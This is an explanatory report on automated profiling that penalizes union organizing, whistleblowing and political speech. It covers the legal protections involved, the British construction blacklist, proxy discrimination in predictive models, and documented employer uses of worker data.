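# Automated profiling that penalizes protected dissent: labor organizing, whistleblowing and political speech

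## What is protected dissent, and what does automated profiling do with it?

Protected activity is conduct that a law shields from punishment, even if an employer or official objects to it. Common examples are organizing co-workers, reporting wrongdoing and criticizing the government. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or predict what they will do. Employers use it to rate applicants, plan schedules and look for staff who might quit or leak documents. Governments use it to decide which travelers, visa applicants or suspects to examine more closely. Profiling penalizes protected activity when it causes someone to lose or be denied a job, a shift or a visa because of something they had a legal right to do. Sometimes an employer or agency intends this, but it can also happen when nobody who built or ran the system was thinking about dissent.

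### Whom each protection binds

Section 7 of the US National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, which means workers acting together over pay or conditions. For example, it protects two cooks who go to their manager together to ask for a fan over the fryer. Workers need not belong to a union or want one, as Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji point out in a white paper for two US advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. The Act covers most private employers but excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and domestic workers in private homes. Government employees and most railroad and airline staff come under other laws. If an app company correctly classifies a delivery driver as a contractor, the driver has no claim under the Act, even though software may direct and rate nearly everything the driver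 does.

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that meets the conditions of a whistleblower law. A typical example is a hospital clerk telling a federal inspector that the hospital bills for tests nobody ran. The United States has no single whistleblower law. One law covers most federal civilian employees, another covers staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud, and others cover workplace safety or particular industries. Each has its own rules on who may report, what they may report, and to whom. A clerk who takes the same facts to a newspaper may lose the protection. Britain's definition is more general. UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) to a recent employment bill describe it as a disclosure that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest and that tends to show a past, present or likely failure of a listed kind.

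Protected dissent also includes political speech and association, such as going to a march, joining a campaign group or posting a complaint about the president. In the United States, the First Amendment protects these activities only against government action. Police forces, border agencies and public employers must respect it, although public employers have more room to restrict what their own staff say. A private firm that dismisses an accountant over a campaign sign does not violate the First Amendment, but some states have laws that forbid such dismissals.

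One act can fall under several of these headings. Nurses who jointly complain to an inspector about short staffing may be both engaging in concerted activity and making protected disclosures. Other acts, such as a contractor's complaint about pay, fall under none of them. The data that a computer collects doesn't show whether an act is legally protected; for example, a door log has the same entry for a birthday party as for an organizing meeting.

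### From a record to a penalty

A hypothetical case shows how profiling usually proceeds. A warehouse worker stays eleven minutes past the end of a break to talk with five others about the heat on the loading dock. The door system, which the employer installed for security, records a badge number, a door and a time, as it does for everyone. Overnight, other software matches the badge number to the worker's schedule, handheld scanner log and a complaint the worker sent to human resources last month about a broken fan. Linking records about the same person or place from separate sources is called data fusion. Together, these individually unremarkable records describe someone who complains and who spends time with co-workers away from the line.

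A model then converts the joined record into a risk score, a number that ranks people or sites by the predicted chance of some outcome. The employer chose the outcome, called the target variable, which here is resignation within six months. In the company's past data, late returns from breaks and recent complaints both tended to precede resignations, so the worker's score rises from 31 to 78 out of 100. The scheduling software favors people who are predicted to stay, so the following month the worker gets nineteen hours a week instead of thirty. That loss of hours is an adverse action, a term that also covers dismissal, a denied visa and closer scrutiny.

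No field in the data recorded organizing. The late return and the complaint were proxies, data points that stand in for a trait or activity because they tend to occur with it. The supervisor who approved the schedule saw a number, perhaps with the words "flight risk" beside it, and could honestly deny knowing about the conversation.

The elements of this example are fairly common. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America, told a US House subcommittee that key cards and GPS let employers quickly spot groups of workers gathering to talk. Steffens added that current systems combine video, screenshots, keystrokes and biometric data and send managers regular summaries. This is a labor advocate's account, and it doesn't count how many employers use such summaries against organizers. Frerick and colleagues list employers' stated reasons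 for monitoring, including safety, theft, accurate measurement of performance and staff turnover. Many of these reasons are good, which is part of the difficulty, because records a company creates for good reasons can later be used in a score it could not have expected.

Profiling can also affect people it never penalizes through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. If the warehouse workers notice that hours shrink after conversations in the break room, they may stop having them, whether or not they are right about the cause. Frerick and colleagues argue that monitoring throughout a shift discourages workers from any contact that the job does not strictly require. A chilling effect doesn't require a penalty or even a real system, since a rumor of one can keep a whole site quiet. Penalties can also occur without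 deterring anyone, if people lose work because of a score that nobody knows about.

### The blacklist on index cards

British construction companies profiled workers for decades without any model. From 1993 to 2009, the Consulting Association kept records on building workers for member companies, which paid a subscription and a further fee for each name they checked. It took over at least some of its records from an earlier group that construction firms had set up after a national strike in the early 1970s. The fullest account of its methods is a statement that lawyers for both the workers and the companies accepted in the High Court in 2016. GMB, one of the unions involved, reprinted it in *Apology for blacklisted workers*. A company faxed in a list of names, and Ian Kerr, who ran the office, checked it against an alphabetical card index. If he found a card for someone on the list, he passed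 on its contents to a designated contact, usually a senior person in human resources. The list was then destroyed.

The cards listed names, dates of birth, national insurance numbers and job histories, along with union roles, suspected politics and complaints about safety or employment rights. Ian Davidson, a member of Parliament, read some of them and published extracts in the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013). One man "drew H&S issues to the attention of site manager", another sold a socialist newspaper, and others had been elected shop stewards or had claimed holiday pay at a tribunal. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, adds that the database held details of politicians, lawyers, academics and journalists who had helped construction workers or written about the industry. The cards covered all three kinds of dissent,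 even if not every safety complaint would have met the legal test for a protected disclosure.

Much of it was guesswork. In the extracts that the Scottish Affairs Committee printed, one man's card held only identifying details and confirmation that he was somebody's son. At least 500 people were added because they were believed to have worked on an extension of London's Jubilee Line between 1997 and 1999, a project with a labor dispute. The office was still waiting to hear whether some of them had played any part in the dispute. It used presence on the site as a proxy for militancy, which a clerk applied by hand.

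Accounts differ on how many people were in the files. The usual figure is 3,213 workers, given in *ICO Dawn Raid Uncovers Covert Database of Construction Workers*, a note by the law firm Hunton on the raid that ended the scheme. The High Court statement refers to a list of 3,300 names and surviving cards for about 1,800 individuals, while Davidson wrote of some 3,200 cards. The number of people listed is therefore fairly certain, but it is unclear how many had their own card. Not everyone on the list lost work. According to the court statement, some workers were refused employment, and one card in Davidson's extracts ends with the note "Co has employed". GMB goes further, stating in its press release that all 3,213 were kept from earning a living. Some companies argued that a list was not a blacklist if it did not lead to automatic refusal. The Scottish Affairs Committee rejected this as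 "verbal gymnastics", since the records had not been compiled to help workers find jobs.

The workers it did affect found the cause hard to trace. One card describes a man a company declined to hire in August 2005. He asked why through a friend, the project manager, who told him he had not passed the company's "security processing" but called him one of the best workers, punctual and never reprimanded. The ICO's *Construction employment deny list* quotes Steve Acheson, an electrician, on the experience: "You've got a job, then you haven't got a job." Some workers did suspect a list, and the extracts mention people who changed their name or national insurance number to get hired.

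Investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, raided Kerr's office in February 2009, and the Association closed. Kerr pleaded guilty to a data protection offense and was fined £5,000, which the construction firm McAlpine paid for him. The ICO issued enforcement notices to 14 companies, as Arnold (2013) explained in a letter to people who might be on the list, but nobody prosecuted the member companies. Britain banned blacklists of trade unionists by regulation in 2010. The main companies faced larger consequences in the civil courts, where they made wide-ranging admissions in October 2015 and apologized the next year. GMB estimated the settlements at around £75 million for 771 claimants, including about £25 million in legal costs.

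### Deliberate targeting and unintended penalties

The companies admitted that a card implied the worker "might pose a risk of unjustified disruption" on a building site. In effect, the card was a risk score with two values. It differs from the warehouse example in its purpose. Managers recorded that a man was a shop steward, and other managers paid to find out, in order to keep such people off their sites. The warehouse employer wanted to know who would resign, and the penalty for organizing was a by-product.

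A system can penalize dissent deliberately even when it relies on indirect data. According to Frerick and colleagues, Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, reportedly used a heat map to track the likelihood of union campaigns in its stores. Its more than two dozen inputs included staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources tipline and distance from a union office. Almost all of these are proxies, but the target was unionization itself. Anyone judging a system therefore has to consider its purpose separately from its data. Investigators can prove a deliberate scheme from instructions, invoices and sometimes card files seized by an inspector, but to find an unintended penalty they have to compare what happened to people who organized with what happened to similar people who did not.

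British law on blacklists still depends on the purpose for which a list is used. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* lets ministers forbid anyone to use a list containing details of trade unionists "for the purposes of discrimination", even if it was compiled for another reason. Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill (Sixteenth sitting) Debate* (2025) records the minister Justin Madders telling the committee that regulations and guidance could make clear that the ban covers lists created by predictive technology. The opposition did not object. The government expects the new rules to take effect in 2027, according to Brightmine's HR guide *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*. The rules would cover a manager who used a resignation forecast to weed out union members but, as the Act is worded, not the warehouse, where hours fell without anyone intending to discriminate.

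## How can a system penalize union activity it was never told about?

The warehouse employer in the earlier example cut an organizer's hours even though it had no record of union activity. Software can produce that result in at least four ways. An employer can build a model to predict organizing directly. It can train a model on a neutral-sounding outcome such as "engagement", using old ratings by managers who disliked organizers. It can run software that flags unusual contact between co-workers as a sign of trouble. Or it can record everyone's minor rule violations and let managers choose which to punish.

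### Models built to predict organizing

An analyst who wants to predict organizing starts with a record of which workplaces had a union petition in the past few years and which did not. The analyst collects what the company knew about each workplace beforehand, such as staff turnover, survey answers and overtime, and fits a model that gives the most weight to the figures that best separate the two groups. The model then ranks today's workplaces by how much they resemble the ones that had petitions. The analyst doesn't need a list of union members, because the past petitions supply the outcome the model is trained to predict.

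Some companies sell predictions of union activity. Frerick and colleagues describe software from Perceptyx, a firm that runs employee surveys. The software combines survey answers with sales figures, productivity and ethnicity to predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organize. Consultants used to do similar work without the software and called it a union vulnerability audit. The account relies on press coverage and the firm's own marketing from 2019 and 2020, so it is good evidence of what the firm offered but weak evidence of how well the predictions worked. The Whole Foods heat map was the same kind of tool, applied to stores.

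*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. It argues that prediction lets an employer start opposing a campaign before workers have organized enough to resist, and spend money only on the sites where a campaign looks likely. Several of its authors have organized workers themselves, and they deliberately excluded employers' accounts from their evidence, so the study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a neutral description of any one campaign.

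An employer can also use prediction to disguise discrimination it already intends. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination laws, that a company could search its data for reliable but obscure stand-ins for a forbidden trait and then use them in hiring. They worried less about this than about accidental discrimination, because job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an expensive disguise. That reasoning fits unions less well, because there is clearly a market for elaborate ways to keep workers from organizing. Frerick and colleagues cite an estimate that US employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms for this purpose.

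### Neutral targets with a hostile history

Most companies that score their staff want to know ordinary things, such as who is engaged, reliable or likely to cause disruption. A computer can't measure these directly, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute. Barocas and Selbst point out that each choice can affect protected groups differently. For "disruption", the obvious choice is past write-ups, because the company already has them on file.

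Suppose two packers raise their voices at a shift meeting, one about football and the other about compulsory overtime. The supervisor laughs off the first and writes up the second as disruptive. After several years of such decisions, the company trains a model on the write-ups. The packers who received them had often filed complaints and often knew people on other shifts, so the model adds points for both. A new packer who complains about a broken heater and has friends on the night shift now gets a high disruption score. This can happen even though the current supervisor may have nothing against unions and the one who wrote the old reports may have retired.

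In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst explain that the software necessarily treats its training examples as true. If managers undervalued a group of workers, a model trained on their records will predict that such workers perform worse. The usual accuracy test doesn't catch this, because a company typically tests the model on old records held back from training. The same managers wrote those records too, so a model that reproduces their hostility will score well.

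In the best-known real case, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants using ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the model marked down features of women's résumés. Amazon edited the model but abandoned it because it could not rule out other biases, as Bashor recounts in the law review article *Algorithmic Union Busting* (2025). Bashor argues that hiring software could also reject applicants with union ties, a risk that the article notes earlier work on such software had not explored. The mechanism would be the same. If recruiters have for years passed over people who once worked at a plant known for its strikes, a model trained on their decisions will pass over them too.

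### Contact between co-workers as an anomaly

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal from past activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it doesn't need examples of bad behavior. A simple version takes the number of colleagues a worker contacted this week, subtracts the worker's usual number, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number normally varies. Suppose a hospital orderly usually messages 8 colleagues a week, with a standard deviation of 3, and this week messages 26. The result is (26 − 8) / 3 = 6, so a system that flags anything above 3 will flag the orderly.

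This number measures only how unusual the week was. The employer assumes that unusual means risky, often for a sensible reason, since someone stealing data may contact people and open files they normally wouldn't. Organizing produces the same pattern. Reiber and colleagues describe organizing as building relationships. Organizers map who works with whom and who trusts whom, which takes many one-on-one conversations. An orderly who starts organizing will therefore contact more people in more departments, as will an orderly who is collecting for a retirement present.

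The method is most sensitive at the start of a campaign. If three people in a department of 200 begin contacting everyone, they stand out from their colleagues, but once half the department has joined the group chat, that much contact is normal. Software that compares workers with one another therefore tends to flag the first organizers and miss those who join later. If it instead compares workers with their own past behavior, it will miss someone who has always talked to everybody. Either comparison requires only message counts, although language models can add information by reading the messages.

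Frerick and colleagues imagine a related system, a scheduling or productivity program that happens to penalize the informal conversations and overlapping shifts in which organizing usually starts. Without flagging anyone, the program could reduce the hours that talkative workers share, and a campaign might never begin.

### Rules that everyone breaks

Even software that treats all workers alike can give a manager a pretext for punishing an organizer. Frerick and colleagues note that automated systems flag technical violations and missed quotas, which many workers will have on their records at some point. An employer who wants to get rid of an organizer can therefore cite one of these flags and hide the real motive.

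In a hypothetical call center, 50 of the 500 workers are organizing a union. Software records every break that runs over by more than a minute. In one month, 350 workers return late at least once: 35 of the organizers and 315 of the others. Managers give warnings to 7 of those 35 organizers and 6 of the 315 others. All 13 warnings cite accurate records, and each looks justified on its own. But managers warned one in five of the organizers who returned late and fewer than one in fifty of the other late workers. A worker could show this disparity only by comparing all 350 cases, using records the employer holds.

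With such software, a supervisor can decide to discipline an organizer and then search months of records for late returns, instead of having to catch one in person. Employers can also relax enforcement when it suits them. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) examines Amazon's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. According to Boguslaw's (2025) news report on the study, Amazon quickly eased working conditions during the campaign so that workers would feel better about their jobs, a tactic Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". Meanwhile, staff at compulsory anti-union meetings scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Managers could use the same monitoring system for both leniency and intimidation.

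### Why deleting the union field changes little

Keeping union membership out of the data does little to prevent all this, since it was never there in the examples above. The legal literature on proxies explains why. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), warned that data mining can turn up useful patterns that are really just existing patterns of exclusion and inequality. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), defined the problem more narrowly. In their account, a neutral practice amounts to proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the company at least partly because it does so.

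Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to a genetic test for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely than other people to carry the risky genes. If the insurer could add each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting anything, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mostly on African Americans, but adding race to the model would not make membership any less predictive. The racial effect is therefore incidental, and Prince and Schwarcz do not count it as proxy discrimination by race.

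A law journal article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives a simpler example. A bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status. In its model, changes of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default, but only because they are associated with divorce. Deleting the marital status field would hardly change the model's predictions.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem either, because the model will use less obvious ones. Cofone, another legal scholar, also thinks blocking protected information is ineffective and would rather alter the training data. How persistent the problem is depends on why the protected trait is useful. Sometimes the trait only stands in for a fact the company could measure. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer that needs tall workers but has no data on height, so its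 model uses applicants' viewing habits to infer their sex, and sex to estimate their height. Once the employer records heights, the model no longer needs these inferences.

Organizing and resignation may be linked partly because they share causes. Bad schedules, for example, drive people both to organize and to quit, so a model with good data on schedules has less to gain from detecting organizers. Other data can't replace information about organizing when the target is something like a strike, which organizing helps cause. If the model loses one sign of organizing, it will put more weight on others. In cases like this, Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination virtually inevitable and expect it to become more effective as data accumulate. But an employer with forty staff and no past campaign may have too few cases for a model to find any pattern.

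Prince and Schwarcz wrote mainly about traits such as race, disability and genetic risk. Unlike these traits, organizing is something people start and stop doing, and they often hide it. But it consists largely of contact with other people, which workplace software records.

### An example with a thousand workers

An invented example shows how well a few weak signals can substitute for the missing field. A company has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are organizing. Its data contain three signals: messages to people outside one's team, a recent complaint to human resources, and breaks shared with the same co-workers. Each signal applies to 60% of the organizers and 10% of the other workers. Within each group the signals are independent, so a worker who shows one is no more likely than the rest of the group to show another.

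If the company flags everyone who shows one particular signal, such as shared breaks, it flags 60 organizers and 90 others. Organizers make up 40% of that list but only 10% of the workforce. If the company requires at least two of the three signals, it flags about 65 organizers and 25 others.

| Rule for flagging a worker | Organizers flagged (of 100) | Others flagged (of 900) | Organizers as share of those flagged |
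|---|---|---|---|
| One particular signal | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| At least two of three signals | about 65 | about 25 | 72% |
| One signal deleted, both of the others required | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| All three signals | about 22 | about 1 | 96% |

Suppose somebody objects to the use of shared breaks, and the company deletes that signal and requires both of the remaining ones. It now flags 36 organizers and 9 others. The deletion has helped some people, since 29 fewer organizers are flagged. But an organizer is still 36 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged, and organizers now make up 80% of the list. That percentage is higher because the new rule is stricter, requiring every available signal.

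A model that predicts resignations would use the same signals in a less visible way. Suppose that 20% of organizers resign within a year, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that nothing else in the data affects resignation. The most accurate forecast for any worker is then:

forecast = 10% + (20% − 10%) × the probability that the worker is organizing, given the signals

For the 90 people who show at least two signals, the probability of organizing is 72%, which gives a resignation forecast of 17.2%. For the other 910, the probability is about 4%, which gives a forecast of 10.4%. The company calls this a resignation score, but it varies only with the probability that someone is organizing.

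Treating the signals as independent is a simplification. In a real company, someone with a grievance about schedules might complain, message other teams and discuss it over lunch without any thought of a union. The signals would then tend to occur together, and each would add less information. In the extreme case, where anyone who shows one signal shows all three, the two-of-three rule does no better than a single signal and flags 60 organizers and 90 others. The result also depends heavily on how common each signal is among organizers. If the signals were independent but each held for only 30% of organizers, the rule would flag about 22 organizers and the same 25 others, so just over half the people on the list would not be organizing.

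### Scores that belong to a site

Scoring whole sites instead of individuals can harm more people who are not organizing. Suppose the company's 1,000 workers are spread evenly over ten sites, and all 100 organizers work at two of them, 50 at each. A site model correctly ranks those two sites highest, and the company cancels a planned raise at both. All 100 organizers lose the raise, including those the individual rule would have missed. So do 100 people who are not organizing, four times as many as the 25 the two-of-three rule flagged by mistake. Anyone who later transfers to either site also loses the raise.

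Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon could respond to a high store score by hiring and firing faster, so that organizers can't build support, or by fixing complaints briefly and withdrawing the improvements once the risk has passed. They do not show that a score led to either. Their broader point, which holds regardless of what Amazon did, is that an organizer who avoids all individual monitoring still works in a store with a score, and being discreet can't lower that score if it depends on staff turnover or safety violations. The people affected would also have trouble noticing, because no colleague at the site is treated better than they are.

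### How a penalty becomes training data

A penalty can also create the evidence for the next one. Suppose that organizers at first resign no more often than anyone else, at 10% a year. On a consultant's advice, the company adopts the two-of-three rule and cuts the hours of the 90 people it flags. With less pay, 27 of them, or 30%, leave within the year. Of the other 910 workers, 91 leave, the usual 10%. The company then trains a model on its own records to predict resignations. The model predicts that people with two or more of the signals are three times as likely to quit, which the cut in hours has made true. The company can't tell from its records how many of the 90 would have stayed on full hours, because it cut the hours of all of them.

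Prince and Schwarcz offer a similar explanation for Amazon's résumé tool. They think men at Amazon probably really had been more productive, because the company's culture favored them. If so, past discrimination had made sex a real predictor of success. They also describe loops that run through several institutions, in which trouble finding steady work leads to poor credit, which makes it harder to get insurance. Similarly, if an organizer is dismissed, the next employer's software might mark them down for the gap in their work history, even if that employer has never heard of the union campaign.

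These loops don't always grow stronger. If most of the flagged workers leave, the next round of data will contain fewer organizers for a model to detect. Those who remain may stop messaging each other and meet at someone's house instead, which weakens the signals. But some precautions produce new data. Reiber and colleagues observe that workers whose employer keeps them apart may turn to digital channels, and that when Starbucks workers used social media to organize across scattered stores, the company could watch them there.

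### Whether an accurate forecast can be a penalty

An employer might reply that it only wanted to know who would resign, that the score predicted this correctly, and that scheduling by it doesn't punish anyone for dissent. This reply has some force. Barocas and Selbst told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that some models discriminate because they are "too good", meaning that they accurately reflect how unevenly society distributes the traits an employer wants. Under the US discrimination rules they were discussing, which cover traits such as race and sex, a model that accurately predicts a job-relevant trait has a good chance of being lawful even if it burdens a protected group. They also conceded that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a useful predictor may track a protected group before it becomes a problem.

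However, the employer is sometimes wrong about what the score predicts. A model trained on write-ups for disruption predicts which workers supervisors will consider disruptive. If people resigned because the company had cut their hours, a model trained on their resignations partly predicts whose hours the company will cut. The employer's reply works only if the outcome is real and the employer did not cause it by penalizing the same people earlier.

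Organizing can have real costs for a business, such as strikes and higher pay. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a law forbids the use of a predictive trait, accuracy is no excuse, because the law is meant to prevent people with that trait from being treated worse. For example, insurers used to discriminate against victims of domestic violence, who were at greater risk of injury and death. Many states banned this anyway, in large part because victims might otherwise avoid seeing a doctor or calling the police. The argument applies well to organizing. The law allows workers to pursue higher pay together, and if companies could penalize everyone likely to do so, fewer people would try. But this argument rests on the purpose of such laws, and it doesn't establish that labor law forbids a penalty nobody intended.

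The employer's reply is most convincing when a signal would predict the outcome even if nobody were organizing. Of the 900 workers in the example who are not organizing, 90 share breaks. If those 90 resign more often than the other 810, shared breaks help predict resignation in general, perhaps because friends tend to leave together. Organizers who share breaks are then in the same position as anyone else who does. If the 90 resign no more often than the 810, the signal is useful only because it picks out organizers. But this comparison requires knowing who is organizing, and organizers have good reason to keep that from their employer.

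Employers can also choose not to use an accurate predictor. Evolv, a company that sold software for forecasting staff turnover, found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It removed this factor because residential segregation ties distance to race, and accepted less accurate forecasts as a result, although Barocas and Selbst add that other companies kept using it. To avoid penalizing organizing, an employer would probably have to remove more than one factor, since the company in the example could delete shared breaks and still flag 36 organizers with its two remaining signals.

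## What have employers been shown to do with worker data?

Employers rarely publish how they look for union activity, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, sales material, workers' accounts and a few legal proceedings. A leaked document can prove that a company had a system and what the system was meant to do, but it seldom records what managers did next. Sales material proves that a product was on offer, but the seller has reason to exaggerate how well it works. Workers know when their hours or duties change but usually can't see the data behind the change. A ruling by a court or labor board is the strongest evidence because the employer has had a chance to respond. Such rulings may stay scarce if John Logan, who studies anti-union consultants at San Francisco State University, is right that this kind of monitoring is too covert to produce many complaints, as he argues in HR Brew's *How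 companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021).

The leaks leave little doubt that employers have scored workplaces and individual workers on how likely they are to unionize. Cases in which someone demonstrably lost a job or a shift because of such a score are much harder to find.

### Store scores at Whole Foods and Amazon

Business Insider revealed the Whole Foods heat map in April 2020, drawing on internal documents and conversations with at least five people who knew about it. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the map gave a risk score to each of the chain's 510 stores. The reporting describes no scores for individual workers. The company grouped the inputs into external risks, store risks and team member sentiment. They included turnover, diversity, tipline calls, local unemployment and the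 share of families living in poverty.

Whole Foods wrote on the map that its purpose was "to identify stores at risk of unionisation", so that the company could send resources to them early. It is unclear what happened to stores with high scores. The resources could have been a better manager, a repaired cooler or a visit from an anti-union consultant. Whole Foods replied that an "overwhelming majority" of its staff preferred a direct relationship with the company to a union, and that its open-door policy let it respond quickly to their needs.

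Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to ask what the company did at high-risk stores and whether it also tracked individuals who joined strikes or talked to the media (Office of Senator Schatz, 2020). They also objected to the use of calls to a supposedly anonymous tipline. If more calls raised a store's score, as seems likely, a worker who reported a blocked fire exit would have made the store look more inclined to unionize.

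Workers at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia have since voted to unionize, WHYY's *Center City Whole Foods workers vote in favor of unionizing* reports. The company said it recognized its workers' right to make an informed decision but believed a union was not needed. Nobody has disclosed whether the map had flagged that store.

Steffens told Congress that Amazon, the parent company, "is now expanding" its surveillance through a mapping system called SPOC, which combines data including local union chapters and the flow of union grant money. But the leaked memo behind this claim dates from 2020, and Reiber and colleagues describe it as a request for money and staff. The memo is good evidence of what some Amazon employees wanted to build, but it doesn't show that Amazon built the system or uses it today.

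Other companies have had similar maps. Matt Antonek, a labor relations consultant, told HR Brew, "I've made these heat maps", and said they combined data such as store performance, turnover and how long managers had been in their jobs. He said the purpose was to find unhealthy stores and learn what concerned the people in them. Antonek was describing his own work, though he named no client.

### Ratings of individual hospital workers

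The most detailed evidence that consultants rate individuals is a spreadsheet from a 2019 union campaign at two hospitals in the Seattle suburbs. Motherboard, the technology section of the news site Vice, obtained the file and described it in 2021. IRI Consultants and at least one other firm worked for the employer, Conifer Health Solutions, during the campaign. The spreadsheet covered 83 workers and recorded their personality, ethnicity, family background, finances, health problems, disciplinary history and union activity. One entry described a worker as "impressionable" and "a single mother" whose rent had gone up, and who would do whatever friends did.

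The consultants rated each worker from one, for someone who recruited supporters or hosted meetings, to five, for someone who publicly campaigned against the union. An anonymous consultant who had worked for IRI told Motherboard that consultants gathered much of this information by watching workers in compulsory meetings and noting who nodded along and what words they used. Software seems to have done little except chart the results. The file therefore resembles the British construction blacklist more than a predictive model, although its immediate purpose was to find arguments that might change workers' votes. For example, the consultants suggested talking to some workers about union dues and to others about seniority.

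The ratings implied that 58% of the workers supported the union, and the union won. Motherboard's account doesn't show that anyone lost pay or work because of a rating. One comment reads "Should have been fired but saved him", without saying why. IRI did not respond to requests for comment. Google, which had also hired IRI, denied that it or any of its consultants had collected such data on its workers or ranked them by how likely they were to join a union. Motherboard had no evidence that IRI had broken labor law by collecting such data there.

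The anonymous consultant called these files standard practice, as did a lawyer at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports unions. In a second leak, in October 2023, someone gave the media a consultant's document containing "intimate details" about nurses, according to Truthout, which also reports that IRI now operates as People Results. Frerick and colleagues identify the employer as St. Peter's Health and say the document included disciplinary records, financial information and family details. The two leaks, both from hospital campaigns, suggest that the practice is established but don't show how many employers use it.

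Motherboard notes that union organizers also record workers' shifts and sympathies and map who knows whom. Jane McAlevey, an organizer who had campaigned against IRI, said the difference from employers' files is consent, since workers offer this information to one another. An employer's file is also more dangerous because the employer decides who works and what they earn.

### Survey software that estimates union risk

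Perceptyx, an employee survey firm, built a similar assessment into ordinary staff surveys. OneZero's *Companies Are Using Employee Survey Data to Predict — and Squash — Union Organizing* described the product in 2020, largely from an interview with Brett Wells, the firm's director of people analytics. The software offered a "union vulnerability index" as a default option. It used 12 million earlier survey responses and outside research to estimate how workers felt about unions from their answers to general statements, such as "My manager treats employees with respect". Wells said a typical client supplied hundreds of data points for each employee who completed a survey.

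A manager could then choose a group, such as high performers with at least two years at the company, and see what percentage was likely to favor a union. Accounts differ on whether the software also covered individuals. HR Brew reported that vendors like Perceptyx could produce a score for each employee, and Frerick and colleagues also describe it as covering individuals. OneZero describes only groups, and its account is the better guide to what clients saw because it comes from the firm itself. The difference matters less when groups are small. If a manager can select just five people and see that 20% of them are likely to favor a union, the manager knows the figure refers to one person. A minimum group size would limit this.

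Wells called the union feature "the cherry on top for some clients" and said it was not central to their decisions. WorkTango, another survey firm, told OneZero that some clients used its software to assess union risk, but that this was not among the top five or ten reasons for buying it. Aaron Crews, the head of data analytics at the law firm Littler Mendelson, was considering a similar tool but was not sure that enough good data existed to make one work. His doubt is useful because his firm represents employers, which gave him little reason to understate the tool's promise.

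Neither company's account includes a client who punished workers because of a prediction, and some predictions may have helped workers. If a survey shows that likely union supporters dislike their benefits, the employer can improve the benefits. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, presents union vulnerability audits this way. One adviser it quotes suggests that employers consider a raise where wages fall below the local average.

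Such assessments are still on sale. LRI, a labor relations consultancy, offers a risk assessment in *I have no idea how vulnerable my location is to union threats* that "X-rays your workforce" and promises to reveal union risk. LRI's *Unions Are Building Workforce Intelligence. Are Employers Ready?* says the purpose of employers' data on turnover, trust and complaints is not "to surveil workers" but to help resolve their concerns and give them a reason to do without a union. Littler Mendelson now has a platform called Littler onDemand. Frerick and colleagues say it gives clients data analysis and predictions, but they don't show that it predicts organizing. Perceptyx advertises early detection of "disengagement, attrition risk, and leadership gaps", but it is unclear whether the firm still sells the union index under that or any other name.

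### Tracking what workers post and write

HelloFresh, the meal kit company, watched social media while workers at its warehouses in California and Colorado were deciding whether to unionize in 2021. Internal messages in Motherboard's *Internal Slacks Show HelloFresh Is Controlling Talk of Unionization* show that staff used a marketing tool called Falcon to find posts about the union and copied them into the company's chat system. One weekly count came to 136 tweets, retweets and mentions, 54 of them from the union, Unite Here. A social media strategist asked colleagues to flag posts by people who said they were employees. A contractor's customer service team also reported union posts on Twitter as spam.

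A HelloFresh spokesperson replied that the company valued feedback from customers and employees, had a duty to correct misinformation, and respected its workers' right to vote either way. Grocery Dive reports that workers later rejected the union by 289 votes to 198. HelloFresh took this as a sign of trust, while Unite Here accused the company of coercing its workers and filed a charge with the labor board. The messages establish the tracking and the request to flag employees, but they do not show managers matching a post to a personnel file or disciplining anyone for it.

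*New Amazon Worker Chat App Would Ban Words Like “Union”* (Klippenstein, 2022) described leaked internal documents about a messaging app Amazon was planning for staff. An automatic filter would have blocked and flagged posts containing words related to unions, along with possible complaints such as "slave labor" and "restrooms". According to Frerick and colleagues, the list also included "grievance" and "pay raise". An Amazon spokesperson said the company had not approved the program, so the documents are evidence only of a plan.

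In an appendix, Frerick and colleagues collect many more examples of what they call algorithmic unionbusting. In one, according to internal documents reported in 2021, McDonald's intelligence team monitored the social media accounts of employees and labor leaders. Former analysts said they had tried to map networks of workers involved in union efforts. Seven entries from a 2024 news report describe companies, including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks, that used AI to gauge employees' mood from their messages. A related tool could identify employees whose messages would otherwise be anonymous. None of the seven entries mentions a union or a penalty, so they are evidence only of a capability that employers could use against organizers. The appendix omits the employers' replies.

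### Three union campaigns compared

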